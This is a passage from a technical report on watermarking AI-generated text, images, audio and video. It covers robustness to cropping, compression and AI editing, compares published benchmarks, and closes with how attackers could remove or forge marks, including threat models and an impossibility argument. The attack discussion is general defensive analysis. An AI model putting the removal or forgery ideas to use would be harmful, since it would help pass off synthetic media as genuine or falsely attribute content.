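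The same law applies to text. The 200-token passage discussed earlier had 130 green tokens and a score of 4.24. A 50-token excerpt from it would have 32.5 green tokens on average. Chance would give 25, with a standard deviation of 3.54, so the average excerpt would score 2.12. With the same share of green tokens, an excerpt would need about 178 tokens to reach the threshold of 4.

Cropping text barely disrupts synchronisation, because the detector computes each token's seed from the tokens just before it. Only the first token of an excerpt lacks this context in the basic green-list scheme, and only the first four do in SynthID-Text.

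### Loss of synchronisation

Suppose an image watermark repeats an 8-by-8-pixel pattern across the picture, and someone trims three columns from the left edge and five rows from the top. Nearly all of the signal is still there, but a detector that starts at the new corner compares every pixel with the wrong part of the pattern, so the score drops to about that of an unmarked picture.

A detector that doesn't know the offset can try all 64 possibilities and keep the highest score. Each try is another chance for a false positive, so the false positive rate per try must be 64 times lower to keep the overall rate at 0.1%. This raises the threshold from about 3.1 to 4.2. The crop with an expected score of 4 now passes only about 44% of the time, compared with 82% when the detector knew the offset.

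If the pattern doesn't repeat, a crop of 256 by 256 pixels could have come from any of 66,049 positions in a picture of 512 by 512, which raises the threshold to about 5.5. If a platform enlarges the crop, it enlarges the pattern too, so the detector also has to search over scales.

The failure of two image watermarks, MBRS and CIN, after cropping shows how much synchronisation matters. As Fernandez, Souček and colleagues (2025) explain in *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking*, the designers trained both on "fake cropping", which blacked out everything outside a rectangle but left the rectangle in its original position. The networks therefore learned to cope with missing signal but not with a shift. Their decoders read at least 98% of the payload bits correctly on unedited pictures, but only 50% after a real crop, which is no better than guessing.

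*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes robustness to geometric changes as one of the requirements that modern watermarking meets least well. Cropping and resizing are especially important because people routinely do both when they edit pictures, repost them or fit them to different screens.

### Repetition and a search for the grid

If a mark repeats across the picture, any large enough crop contains some complete copies. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, in *Where is the Watermark?*, presented at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2026, combine this idea with the green and red lists used for text. Their method, MELB, works as follows:

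1. The embedder divides the picture into blocks of 96 by 96 pixels, and each block into 144 sub-blocks of 8 by 8.
2. For each block, the secret key and the block's average colour determine which ranges of values are green and which are red.
3. A wavelet transform summarises each sub-block's coarse brightness as a number. If the number is in a red range, the embedder moves it to the middle of the nearest green one.

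The average colour has a similar role to the preceding tokens in a text watermark. The detector can recompute it from the block, wherever the block ends up after a crop. Using the colour also varies the pattern between blocks, which makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out. The embedder rounds the colour to the nearest multiple of 30 so that small edits rarely change it.

In an unmarked block, about 72 of the 144 numbers should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 6. The detector counts a block as marked if at least 82 are green, which should happen in only 5% of unmarked blocks. In practice, it counted 17% to 19% of the area of unmarked pictures as marked. One likely reason is that neighbouring sub-blocks look alike, so they aren't independent evidence. The threshold for the whole picture is therefore calibrated on real images.

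After a crop, the detector has to find the grid. The extended version of *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) describes a brute-force search over up to 9,216 starting positions (96 × 96). This search requires a stricter threshold. Without the search, requiring half of the blocks to count as marked gave a false positive rate (FPR) of 1.4% on ordinary photographs. With the search, 80% of the blocks had to count as marked for an FPR of about 1%.

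Small pictures are harder to protect against cropping because they contain few blocks. A 640 by 480 pixel photograph has 30 complete blocks, and cropping it to half its area with the same proportions leaves between 6 and 12 of them intact. Bulychev and colleagues got their best crop results on the datasets with larger pictures.

### Local marks and training on crops

Another approach is to make every part of a picture readable on its own. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, treat detection as dividing the picture into marked and unmarked areas. Their detector network, WAM, estimates for each pixel whether it is marked and what the 32 bits of the payload are. It reports a mark if a large enough share of the pixels appear marked (7% in the main tests), and it reads the payload by averaging the estimates from those pixels only. The pixels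 that a crop removes therefore don't dilute the result.

WAM learns to do this from damaged examples. Training replaces random areas of a marked picture with the unmarked original, then crops, resizes, rotates or compresses the result. Each crop keeps between 33% and 100% of the picture's height and, independently, of its width, so resizing the crop to the detector's fixed input of 256 by 256 pixels can also stretch the picture.

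The disadvantage is a small payload. Sander and colleagues found it hard to train WAM with more than 32 bits and note that systems with over 100 bits, such as EditGuard, do not survive crops.

Both WAM and MELB can produce a detection map, which shows where in a picture the mark is present. When Bulychev and colleagues inserted two people into a marked picture, the map showed an unmarked cluster where the people stood. EditGuard makes its map from a separate, fragile watermark that breaks where someone has edited the picture. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) points out that when a method uses two marks, finding the one that shows location doesn't guarantee that the one with the payload is also there.

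### Reference patterns for realignment

A provider can also keep its existing watermark and add a second signal used only to show how the picture has moved. SyncSeal, by Fernandez and colleagues, adds this signal after the main watermark. A network later estimates where the four corners of the circulating picture lay in the original. Software uses the estimate to move the picture back to its original position, and the usual detector then looks for the main watermark.

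For 512 by 512 pixel images and a crop setting of 0.5, the estimated corners were off by about 7 pixels on average. Using these estimates raised TrustMark's bit accuracy from 53% to 92% and CIN's from 50% to 83%. MBRS improved only from 50% to 57%, so it evidently needs a more exact position. WAM, which was already robust to crops, fell from 99% to 97%.

SyncSeal took about 12 milliseconds to estimate the change on a 2017 graphics processor. The earlier realignment method of Jovanović and colleagues, which embeds four messages, one in each quarter of a picture, took 565 milliseconds and supports only crops that keep one of the original corners. Moderate changes in brightness or compression also sometimes led it to detect a crop or rotation that had never happened, and trying to reverse that change destroyed the main mark.

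A provider that stores its outputs could use ordinary image-matching software to align a cropped copy with the original, so it would need no reference pattern. Detection would then no longer be blind, because it would require the original.

### Marks in the starting noise

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the starting noise is a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, and each position roughly corresponds to a patch of the picture. Cropping removes patches needed to recover some of the noise. If someone enlarges the crop to full size, running the model backwards still gives a complete grid, but the surviving pattern is stretched and out of place.

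Tree-Ring is sensitive to missing patches because it writes its key into the Fourier transform of the whole grid, where every value depends on every position. Gaussian Shading is sensitive to the shift, because its 64 copies of each bit help only if the remaining numbers stay in place. If those numbers move, the detector decrypts each sign with the wrong part of the key and takes its majority vote over random bits.

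Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, argue that this weakness is inherent. They prove that rotating, scaling or shifting a picture changes the recovered noise, even after a mathematical transform that normally cancels such changes. They also derive a limit on how far the recovered pattern *ŵ′* can be from the embedded pattern *w*:

$$\lVert w-\hat w'\rVert\le L_{F^{-1}}\,(1+L_T)\,L_F\,r$$

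Here *r* is the error without any edit. *L<sub>F</sub>*, *L<sub>T</sub>* and *L*<sub>F<sup>−1</sup></sub> are the maximum factors by which generation, the edit and the backward run can each enlarge a difference. Detection is certain if the right-hand side is smaller than the detector's tolerance. The guarantee covers only mild edits because the diffusion process can enlarge differences in both directions and a lower FPR requires a smaller tolerance.

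The argument is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The proof rules out only perfect recovery, which a detector with some tolerance doesn't need. The formula gives a worst case, so an edit outside the guaranteed range may still leave a readable mark.

Lee and Cho (2026), in *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking*, describe HSTR and HSQR, two methods from their earlier work that put the pattern in the centre of the grid. Any crop that keeps more than half the width and half the height includes the centre, but a small crop from a corner may miss it. According to *FARI* (2026), GaussMarker combines a Fourier pattern like Tree-Ring's with a payload like Gaussian Shading's to offset their weakness to geometric changes. *AnchorMark* (2026) puts a reference pattern in the centre of the noise and the payload around it, but does so to undo rotation.

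### Measured results

Published tests define crops differently, and some don't report an FPR:

| Watermark | Tested by | Crop | Resized afterwards | FPR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELB | Bulychev and colleagues | Half of the area removed | None described | About 1% | 76% to 91% found |
| WAM | Sander and colleagues | Labelled 50% | Yes | 0.04% | 99.6% found |
| WAM | Sander and colleagues | Labelled 20% | Yes | 0.04% | 99.7% found |
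| TrustMark | Sander and colleagues | Labelled 50% | Yes | 2.88% | 1.9% found |
| Tree-Ring | Fernandez and colleagues | Setting of 0.5 | Yes, for realignment | 1% | 1% found; 72% with SyncSeal |
| RingID | Lee and Cho | Scale of 0.3 | Not stated | None | Right key for 55.9% |
| HSQR | Lee and Cho | Scale of 0.3 | Not stated | None | Right key for 99.9% |

WAM has the strongest results, with a much lower false positive rate than most of the others. The size of its crops is unclear because the results are labelled 20% and 50%, but the paper's list of settings gives 33% and 50% of each edge, which would leave about a tenth and a quarter of the area. On average, the decoder misread about one of WAM's 32 payload bits at the 50% setting and nearly four at the 20% setting.

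A watermark can survive cropping even if its detector doesn't work pixel by pixel. In the same tests, an older method called FNNS, which adjusts each picture until a fixed network decodes the right bits, detected the watermark in 98.5% and 99.2% of the cropped pictures at an FPR of 0.1%. TrustMark detected no more marked pictures than expected by chance at its FPR.

The Tree-Ring result separates the two harms of a crop, misalignment and lost signal. Without realignment, the detector found the watermark in almost none of the cropped pictures, and with realignment it found it in 72%. It found the watermark in 99% of uncropped pictures, so the remaining gap must come from the lost signal and errors in the realignment.

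The HSQR figure is evidence that some watermarks in the starting noise can survive cropping, but it comes from an easier task. The software assumed that the picture carried a key from a fixed list and only had to choose the right one, so the test didn't measure false positives. If the crops also stayed in their original position, as in fake cropping, the test measured only the effect of losing signal. HSQR differs from RingID in more than its central placement, so the comparison doesn't show how much the placement helped.

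### Trimmed audio and video

Trimming a recording is cropping in time. By the square-root law, cutting a 12-second clip to 3 seconds halves the score. The trimmed clip may also start partway through a unit that carries the mark. In the speech model Moshi, for example, each token lasts about 80 milliseconds, so a detector could try eight starting points 10 milliseconds apart. If a mark instead repeats a payload once a second, a clip shorter than two seconds may not contain a complete copy.

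A speed change is harder to correct because the error grows along the recording. At 1.1 times normal speed, the detector is one Moshi token out of step after 0.8 seconds. Jovanović and colleagues marked Moshi's tokens and tested 12-second clips at a false positive rate of 1%. Their detector found the mark in at least 97% of unedited clips, but in at most 24% after changes such as a speed-up. AudioSeal, a post-hoc mark that a detector can locate within a recording, did better and was detected in 55%. The researchers also considered using AudioSeal as a reference signal to realign the clips, but found that it wasn't precise enough after such edits.

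The square-root law probably overstates the harm of trimming a video that has a mark in every frame, because neighbouring frames are so similar that the discarded ones would have added little independent evidence.

Cropping the frames themselves is more damaging. Turning a widescreen video (16:9) into a vertical one (9:16) at full height keeps about 32% of the area, which would lower an idealised score to 56% of its original value. But if every frame is cropped the same way, a detector can combine many frames to find the crop's position, and it only has to do this once.

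### A marked fragment in unmarked content

Someone may also cut a piece out of a marked picture and paste it into a photograph. Suppose the piece scores 4 standard deviations on its own and covers a tenth of the new picture. If the detector adds up evidence over the whole picture, the other nine tenths add no signal but make the variance of the noise ten times larger, so the score falls to 4/√10, or about 1.3.

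A local detector avoids this dilution. Sander and colleagues pasted marked pieces covering 10% of the area onto other backgrounds. At an FPR of 0.04%, WAM found all of them and read 96.5% of the bits correctly, while TrustMark and another neural watermark, HiDDeN, found about 1%. WAM also recovered five different messages from five marked areas of 10% each in one picture, but it failed when the picture had also been flipped, changed in contrast and compressed.

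WAM can still miss small fragments. With a threshold of 7% of the pixels, it would miss a fragment that covers 5% of a picture even if it classified every pixel correctly. In a separate test on AI-generated images, WAM found every spliced picture at an FPR of 1% but none at 0.01%, where the Stable Signature still found 81%. The test used only 1,000 unmarked images, too few to measure an FPR of 0.01%, so one unusual image may have raised WAM's threshold above the share of pixels a fragment could supply.

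Quoting a chatbot in a longer article has the same effect. If the 200-token passage with 130 green tokens appears among 800 human-written tokens, the expected total is 530 green tokens out of 1,000, and the score falls from 4.24 to 1.9. A detector could instead test every run of 200 tokens, one of which would be the marked passage. But there are 801 such runs, and after correcting for that many tests, the chance of a false match this strong is up to about 0.9%. The passage would therefore be detected at an FPR of 1% but not at 0.1%. In practice the passage's length would also be unknown, and each extra length tested would make the correction stricter.

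## What must a watermark do to survive compression and everyday editing?

Cropping removes whole regions of a picture, while lossy compression keeps every region but discards detail throughout, mostly detail that people hardly notice. An invisible watermark is also hard to notice, so compression tends to remove it too. To survive, the mark must be too faint for people to see but strong enough, or well enough placed, to remain in the compressed file.

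### One JPEG coefficient

JPEG software separates a picture's brightness from its colours and usually stores the colours at half the resolution. It divides the brightness and colour data into blocks of 8 by 8 values and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, which range from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient, a number that gives its strength. The software divides this number by a preset quantisation step, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores it. When someone opens the file, the software multiplies the stored number by the step, but it can't restore what the rounding removed.

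Suppose a coefficient is 33, and a watermark raises it by 3 or by 8. The table shows the value after compression.

| Quantisation step | No mark (33) | Mark of +3 (36) | Mark of +8 (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 32 | 48 |
| 4 | 32 | 36 | 40 |

With a step of 16, the +3 mark vanishes because 33 and 36 both become 32. The +8 mark survives because it lifts the value past 40, the midpoint between 32 and 48. With a step of 4, both marks survive.

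A stronger mark is more likely to survive but easier to see. After the coarse rounding, the +8 mark has changed the coefficient by 16, which might go unnoticed in gravel but leave a visible blotch in a clear sky. The provider also has to choose the strength without knowing how coarsely other people will compress the picture. In the table that most JPEG software uses, the brightness steps at quality 50 run from 10 for some coarse patterns to 121 for some fine ones. At quality 90 the steps are about a fifth as large, and at quality 10 they are up to five times as large.

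### Low frequencies and many coefficients

A watermark that adds 3 to each coefficient can survive compression that rounds coefficients to multiples of 16, if the encoder spreads the mark over many coefficients. A coefficient of 38, for example, rounds to 32 without the mark and to 48 with it. If the coefficients are spread evenly over a wide range, the mark moves three in 16 across a midpoint between multiples. Each of these changes by 16, so the average change across all the coefficients is still 3.

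A detector with the key can add up these changes. Over 1,000 coefficients with a standard deviation of 20, the expected score before compression is 3 × √1000 / 20, or 4.7 standard deviations. Rounding adds a little noise, which lowers the score to about 4.6.

Spreading the mark doesn't help in the finest patterns, where most coefficients are close to zero and the steps are large. With a step of 100, every value between −50 and 50 becomes 0, whether or not it carries a mark of 3, so repeating the mark across a thousand such values would still leave only zeros.

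Designers therefore favour low and middle frequencies, the coarser patterns that JPEG keeps more precisely. JPEG does this because people notice errors in those patterns, which also makes a watermark harder to hide there. MELB, the block-based method described earlier, changes the coarse brightness of small squares. According to *Where is the Watermark?*, it withstands common changes such as JPEG compression about as well as existing techniques.

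### Training through simulated compression

A neural watermark encoder can learn where to put the signal, but the rounding done during compression makes it hard to train. Training adjusts a network by calculating how a tiny change in its output would affect the decoder's errors. A tiny change in a coefficient usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the encoder.

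The usual remedy is to replace rounding with a smooth approximation during training. The networks may then learn a mark that survives the approximation but not real JPEG compression. MBRS addresses this by training with both real and simulated JPEG compression. It was still one of the two watermarks that failed after a real crop, which shows that robustness to one change doesn't always carry over to another.

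Gowal and colleagues say researchers still know little about how well neural networks generalise from one kind of edit to another, so the team tried to list, implement and tune every relevant edit. When Google DeepMind (2023) announced SynthID, it said that simple resizing could remove some earlier invisible marks, and that it had designed SynthID to survive filters, colour changes and the lossy compression common in JPEG files.

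A published picture may also be compressed in a format that did not exist when the provider marked it. Google can update the decoder at any time, as Gowal and colleagues point out, but it can't change the marks in pictures already in circulation. A retrained decoder might read damaged marks better, but only if the new format preserves some of the signal.

### Video, audio and learned codecs

A video codec such as H.264 stores some frames in full and builds most of the others from blocks copied from neighbouring frames, plus a correction. It transforms and rounds the correction much as JPEG does. If a watermark changes from one frame to the next, the change is stored in the correction, where coarse rounding can erase it. The decoded frame then keeps the old pattern, copied from the earlier frame. A pattern that stays the same is easier to preserve, but it can't give each frame its own message.

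Video software often controls the amount of compression with a number called the constant rate factor, or CRF. A higher CRF means smaller files and coarser rounding, with the rounding step roughly doubling for every six points. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* tests the newer H.265 at CRF 28 and H.264 at CRF 23 and 30. The H.264 rounding step is a little over twice as large at 30 as at 23.

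MP3 and similar audio codecs save space by storing sounds less precisely where louder ones mask them. SynthID's audio watermark also relies on masking, so compression can remove detail in the same places where the watermark is hidden. Google DeepMind says the watermark is robust to MP3 compression, added noise and changes of speed, but gives no detection rates with that statement.

Learned codecs are harder to plan for. One neural network reduces a picture to a short code, and another rebuilds the picture from it, filling in plausible detail that may not match the original. The rebuilt picture can therefore look sharp but lack its mark. Designers also have no fixed table of steps to work around. Gowal and colleagues say they tested SynthID-Image against variational autoencoders, a family of networks that many learned codecs use, and made sure the mark survived weak versions. They don't report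 rates for this test either.

### Screenshots and chains of platforms

A picture on social media has often been processed several times. Suppose one platform uses a step of 4 for the coefficient in the example and the next uses 16. The +3 mark survives the first platform as a difference between 36 and 32, but the second platform rounds both to 32. A mark has to survive the harshest round of processing and also the combined damage from the milder ones.

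A screenshot often changes a picture's size, even when it involves no lossy compression. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) simulates a screenshot and social-media sharing by shrinking the picture to 75% of its resolution, compressing it at JPEG quality 70 and enlarging it again. If 75% applies to each side, only 56% of the pixels remain after the shrinking. Enlarging the picture restores its size but not the fine detail.

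*CLaW* (2026) describes a watermark for diffusion models and tests it on real screenshots and phone photographs of marked pictures on a screen, with 100 images for each. The decoder read 99.04% of the payload bits correctly from the screenshots and 84.21% from the phone photographs. Photographing a screen adds blur, glare and a tilted viewpoint, and the phone may also sharpen or denoise the picture.

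At 84% accuracy, a decoder would read about 84 bits of a 100-bit payload correctly, well above the 74 matches needed to confirm one known payload at a false positive rate of one in a million. But the other 16 bits would be wrong, twice as many as the strongest TrustMark code described earlier can correct. A decoder could therefore use a phone photograph to confirm a suspected source but not to identify an unknown one.

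Real platforms can differ greatly in how much they damage a watermark. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) reports ten scores for images that passed through two platforms, A and B. Seven scores stayed within three percentage points of the values measured after a very light blur. The other three fell from over 99% to between 56% and 62% on platform A, and to 2.5% or less on platform B. When software resized the images, the same three scores stayed above 99% at a setting of 256 but fell to about 1% or less at 192. Platform B may have shrunk the images in a similar way, though its processing could also have differed in other ways.

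### How to test robustness fairly

Those three scores also show why an edit should be tested at a range of strengths, including the ones that people and platforms commonly use. The scores were the highest of the ten at a resize setting of 256 and by far the lowest at 192.

Benchmarks have improved in some of these respects. According to *WARP* (2026), a recent benchmark, an early one by Kutter and Petitcolas set out common kinds of change and required testers to judge robustness and visual quality together. Kutter and Petitcolas defined a procedure but did not compare particular watermarks. WAVES, published in 2024, was the first substantial comparison. It included 20 attacks, from simple distortions to adversarial methods, but only three watermarks.

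Gowal and colleagues criticise WAVES and the tests of the Stable Signature for leaving out several kinds of noise, and the tests of Gaussian Shading for leaving out rotations and flips. They also object to testing edits at fixed strengths. Neural networks may handle a slight rotation worse than a quarter turn, yet testers tend to pick a strong rotation or heavy compression and assume that anything milder is easier to withstand.

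Watermarks also need testing against combined edits, since people often crop a picture, brighten it and then post it to a platform that compresses it. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* includes one test sequence that applies H.264 compression at CRF 30, halves the brightness and crops away half the area.

A fair test also uses the same detection threshold for every picture, because a deployed detector has no record of which edits a picture has had. Setting a separate threshold for compressed pictures can make the results look better than a real service could achieve.

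The test must also limit how strong the edits can be, because no watermark survives an edit that turns the picture solid black. Gowal and colleagues include edits that are easy to make on a phone or in a social-media app, and limit their strength to what human raters consider reasonable, meaning that the picture still has acceptable quality and shows the same content.

Researchers disagree about how much editing a watermark should survive. *Where is the Watermark?* treats halving the brightness as out of scope because a malicious person is unlikely to distort a picture so visibly, but *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* tests this change. Including it seems better for everyday editing, since people darken pictures for effect and a dark picture of a flooded station can still mislead someone.

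### Google's test of SynthID-O

In the most detailed published comparison, Gowal and colleagues applied 30 edits to photographs marked with SynthID-O or one of seven other watermarks. They group the edits into colour, noise, overlays, quality, spatial changes and combinations. The main results are for pictures of 512 by 512 pixels.

The test had two settings. In the random setting, the strength of each edit was drawn at random from a range. In the worst setting, it was the most severe value, typically one end of that range. Each watermark had a single threshold, which gave an average false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% across the edits in the worst setting. The table gives the share of watermarked pictures that each detector found, or the midpoint where tied scores produced a range of results.

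| Watermark | All edits, random | All edits, worst | Colour, worst | Quality, worst | Spatial, worst | Combinations, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 100% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 98.06% |
| WAM | 90.62% | 83.37% | 84.0% | 99.4% | 76.0% | 56.0% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 88.8% | 76.8% | 99.7% | 99.98% | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| TrustMark-Q | 78.8% | 68.8% | 99.0% | 99.99% | 25.8% | 21.5% |
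| StegaStamp | 72.5% | 66.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 15.6% | 27.5% |
| VideoSeal 0.0 | 78.6% | 61.6% | 66.3% | 82.4% | 39.1% | 28.4% |
| InvisMark | 70.2% | 60.3% | 69.6% | 76.5% | 50.1% | 7.4% |
| TrustMark-P | 66.5% | 54.4% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 25.1% | 4.5% |

In the worst setting, SynthID-O missed about three marked pictures in 1,000, while WAM, the next best, missed about 166. Overlays such as text and logos had little effect on detection by any of the eight methods, and all of them found more than 80% of marks under the strongest noise.

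Gowal and colleagues give no separate figures for cropping or JPEG compression, and their nearest categories are spatial and quality edits. StegaStamp, TrustMark-Q and VideoSeal 1.0 did about as well as SynthID-O on quality edits, so SynthID-O's lead comes mainly from spatial edits and combinations. Combinations had a much larger effect than quality edits alone. TrustMark-Q, for example, fell from 99.99% to 21.5%.

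Under the strongest combinations, SynthID-O's decoder read 89.46% of the payload bits correctly, misreading about 14 of the 136 on average.

Google ran the test itself, on a SynthID variant that it offers to partners, so the figures don't directly describe the version used in Google's own products. Google's team also chose the edits. It had spent years tuning SynthID against its own list of edits, while the designers of the other watermarks had trained for different lists. In one respect the test favoured the rivals. All except WAM lacked a usable detection score, so Gowal and colleagues gave those watermarks' detectors the correct payload in advance.

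Edits of random strength can be harder for a watermark to survive than the most severe ones. WAM detected 84.0% of marks under the most severe colour changes but only 81.3% when the strength was random, which supports the argument against testing only extremes. The threshold kept the false positive rate at 0.1% only on average, so the rate could have been higher for particular edits.

The ranking of the other watermarks depended partly on image size. When Gowal and colleagues first resized the images to the size each watermark was built for, VideoSeal 1.0 overtook WAM on random edits, scoring about 87% to WAM's 82%. SynthID-O again scored 99.98% and 99.72%. At the images' original sizes, which average 469 by 387 pixels, it still detected more than 97% of marks in the worst setting and led the next best by 17 percentage points.

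Gowal and colleagues tested only on photographs, because they consider realistic images the most likely source of misinformation. The watermark may therefore perform worse on logos, pixel art and other images with little texture.

### Reports from outside the laboratory

Reports from outside Google are less systematic. In 2026 a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms, partly as screenshots. SynthID's mark was still detectable, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This is good evidence that the mark can survive ordinary sharing, but it doesn't show how often the mark survives. If a picture lost its mark, a checker would find nothing, so the case would be unlikely to make the news as a failure of SynthID.

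In January 2026, the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest, and it showed signs of alteration. The Intercept reported in *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored Photo* (2026) that Google's tool gave contradictory answers about whether Google's AI had altered the picture. Compression alone can't explain why the answer changed for the same file. Different copies might have scored on either side of the detection threshold, or the tool might have run or reported the check inconsistently.

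*CLaW* compares watermarks under more controlled conditions, though its developers had a stake in the result. It tested combined edits and AI restoration on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. CLaW's own watermark did best when JPEG compression was combined with either blur and noise or cropping and resizing. Gaussian Shading and GaussMarker did better after brightness changes and overlays, and after restoration, but poorly after cropping and resizing. RivaGAN, an older video watermark, did fairly well after cropping but badly after AI denoising.

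### AI-based editing

Many apps now let people use a generative model to remove an object or change the weather in a photo. Such an edit can erase the watermark even if the person isn't trying to remove it.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, explain why. A typical diffusion editor adds random noise to the picture, then rebuilds it according to the user's instruction. If *x* is the original picture and *m* the small change made by the watermark, the noisy version is

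$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+m)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where ε is random noise and ᾱ<sub>t</sub> falls from 1 towards 0 as the edit gets stronger. The noise covers the faint mark long before it hides the station or the floodwater. The network then rebuilds a natural-looking picture, and in doing so it tends to treat whatever remains of the mark as more noise to remove.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the mark changes each of the 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 colour picture by 0.01, or a little over one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Even a detector that knew the original picture and the exact pattern of the mark could expect a score of no more than

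$$z=0.01\sqrt{786{,}432}\,\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

from the noisy version. At ᾱ<sub>t</sub> = 0.5, this is 8.9 standard deviations. At 0.1 it is 3.0, just below the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%. A real detector has to work without the original, so it would lose the mark sooner. Rebuilding can't bring the mark back if the network has only the noisy version to work from, though some editors also consult the original picture and may carry more of the mark over.

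Qi and colleagues describe their result tables as hypothetical, so the paper supports the reasoning but doesn't show how often real edits erase marks. They suggest building the mark into the generation process or tying it to the picture's content. The restoration results in *CLaW* fit the first suggestion, since Gaussian Shading and GaussMarker both put their patterns in the starting noise. A mark can also survive when an edit changes only a small area. If an app rebuilds a litter bin and leaves the other pixels alone, a detector that works locally can still find the mark in the rest of the picture.

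AI editing can also add a mark. Google Photos puts SynthID into pictures edited with its generative tool Reimagine. Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warns that some edits are too small to mark and detect, such as recolouring a small background flower. An edited picture may therefore lose the mark of the system that made it and gain the mark of the system that edited it. The detector would still show that AI was involved but would point to the wrong origin.

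People who post a picture may also not know that an editing tool has marked it. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, and that the people who posted them denied this. The detector could still have been right, since someone else could have used an AI tool on a picture before it was posted. But Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the results needed correcting.

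## How far can a watermark withstand someone who sets out to remove or forge it?

Ordinary edits damage a watermark only by accident, but an attacker can search for the change that damages it most, or try to put the mark on content the provider never made. How well a watermark resists attack depends on the attacker's aim, access and budget.

### Aims, access and budget

Gowal and colleagues treat removal and forgery as an attacker's main aims. Removal lets an AI picture of a flooded station pass as a photograph. Forgery can attribute a harmful picture to a company whose model didn't make it, or make a genuine photograph of a flood look AI-generated. Attackers may also try to learn the key, alter the payload or copy the networks, usually as a step towards removal or forgery.

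| Access | Who might have it | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Marked outputs only | Any user of the service | Copying a mark; general-purpose removal |
| A detector's answers | Users of a public or partner detector | Checking whether an attack has worked |
| Marked and unmarked versions of one picture | Customers who have their own pictures marked | Isolating the mark |
| The weights of the encoder or detector | Anyone, if the provider publishes them; otherwise insiders and thieves | Calculating the most damaging change |

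An attack is black-box if the attacker can only use the system from outside, and white-box if the attacker has its weights. Attacks are also limited by how many queries and how much computing power the attacker can use, and by how much damage to the picture the attacker will accept. Attackers may accept visible flaws, while the provider has to keep the mark invisible.

If a provider publishes its detector, removal becomes so easy that Gowal and colleagues consider removal a less relevant threat. Forgery then matters more, because people may still rely on a positive result.

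### Average and worst-case robustness

In Google's tests, SynthID-O's detector found 99.98% of marked pictures after edits of random strength. That figure is an average, and an attacker doesn't choose edits at random. To train for the worst case, Google would have to replace the average over edits with the most damaging edit:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\tau\in T}\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x))),+1\big)+\max_{\tau\in T}\ell\big(g(\tau(x)),-1\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

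Here *T* is the set of changes the attacker can make. The first maximum represents the best attempt at removal and the second the best attempt at forgery.

An edit designed to defeat a watermark can affect the detector far more than a random edit of the same size. Suppose a detector multiplies each of the 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 colour picture by +1 or −1, according to a secret pattern, and adds up the results. If someone randomly raises or lowers every value by one brightness level, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 887, the square root of 786,432. If every change opposes the pattern, the total falls by 786,432. The second edit is just as faint but has about 887 times the effect, and a test with random edits would practically never find it.

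Neural detectors have similar weak directions. An attacker who has the detector's weights can calculate these directions. An attacker without the weights can sometimes find them using a substitute network, because changes that fool one network often fool another. Gowal and colleagues say that hardening a watermark against many kinds of attack either reduces its performance or makes it more visible.

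Another class of attack tries to remove the mark by rebuilding the picture with a generative model. *Reject and Report* tested two ready-made attacks of this kind on two watermarks embedded in the starting noise. The detectors missed 2% to 14% of the rebuilt pictures, depending on the watermark, the attack and the prompts. Neither attack was designed for these watermarks, so the results don't show what a tailored attack could achieve.

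### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can resist every computationally feasible attack. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark resists only a stated set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words.

Their definition of removal is broader than it might seem. Let *Q*(*x*, *y*) be the quality of a response *y* to a prompt *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who turns *y* into *y′* breaks the watermark with probability at least ε if

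$$\Pr\big[\text{Detect}_k(x,y')=0\ \text{ and }\ Q(x,y')\ge Q(x,y)\big]\ge\epsilon$$

where *k* is the key. Nothing here requires *y′* to mean the same as *y*. A student who wants to hand in an AI essay doesn't need a paraphrase of it, because another essay that would earn the same grade is just as useful.

One of the argument's two premises is that the attacker can judge quality, at least up to the level of the marked model's own responses. Zhang and colleagues support this with the common view that checking work is easier than producing it. The marked model itself could grade the responses.

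The other premise is that small random changes can turn the marked response into many other good ones. A single change needs only some fixed chance of preserving quality, since the attacker can discard changes that make the response worse. But a long enough series of changes must be able to reach any other good response, and must eventually "mix", meaning the result no longer depends on the starting response.

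If both premises hold, a fully mixed response doesn't depend on the marked original, so it doesn't depend on the key either. The detector therefore flags it about as often as it flags unmarked text, which is at most its false positive rate (FPR), and the attack succeeds with a probability close to 1 − FPR. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the watermark works, and it holds even if the detector is secret.

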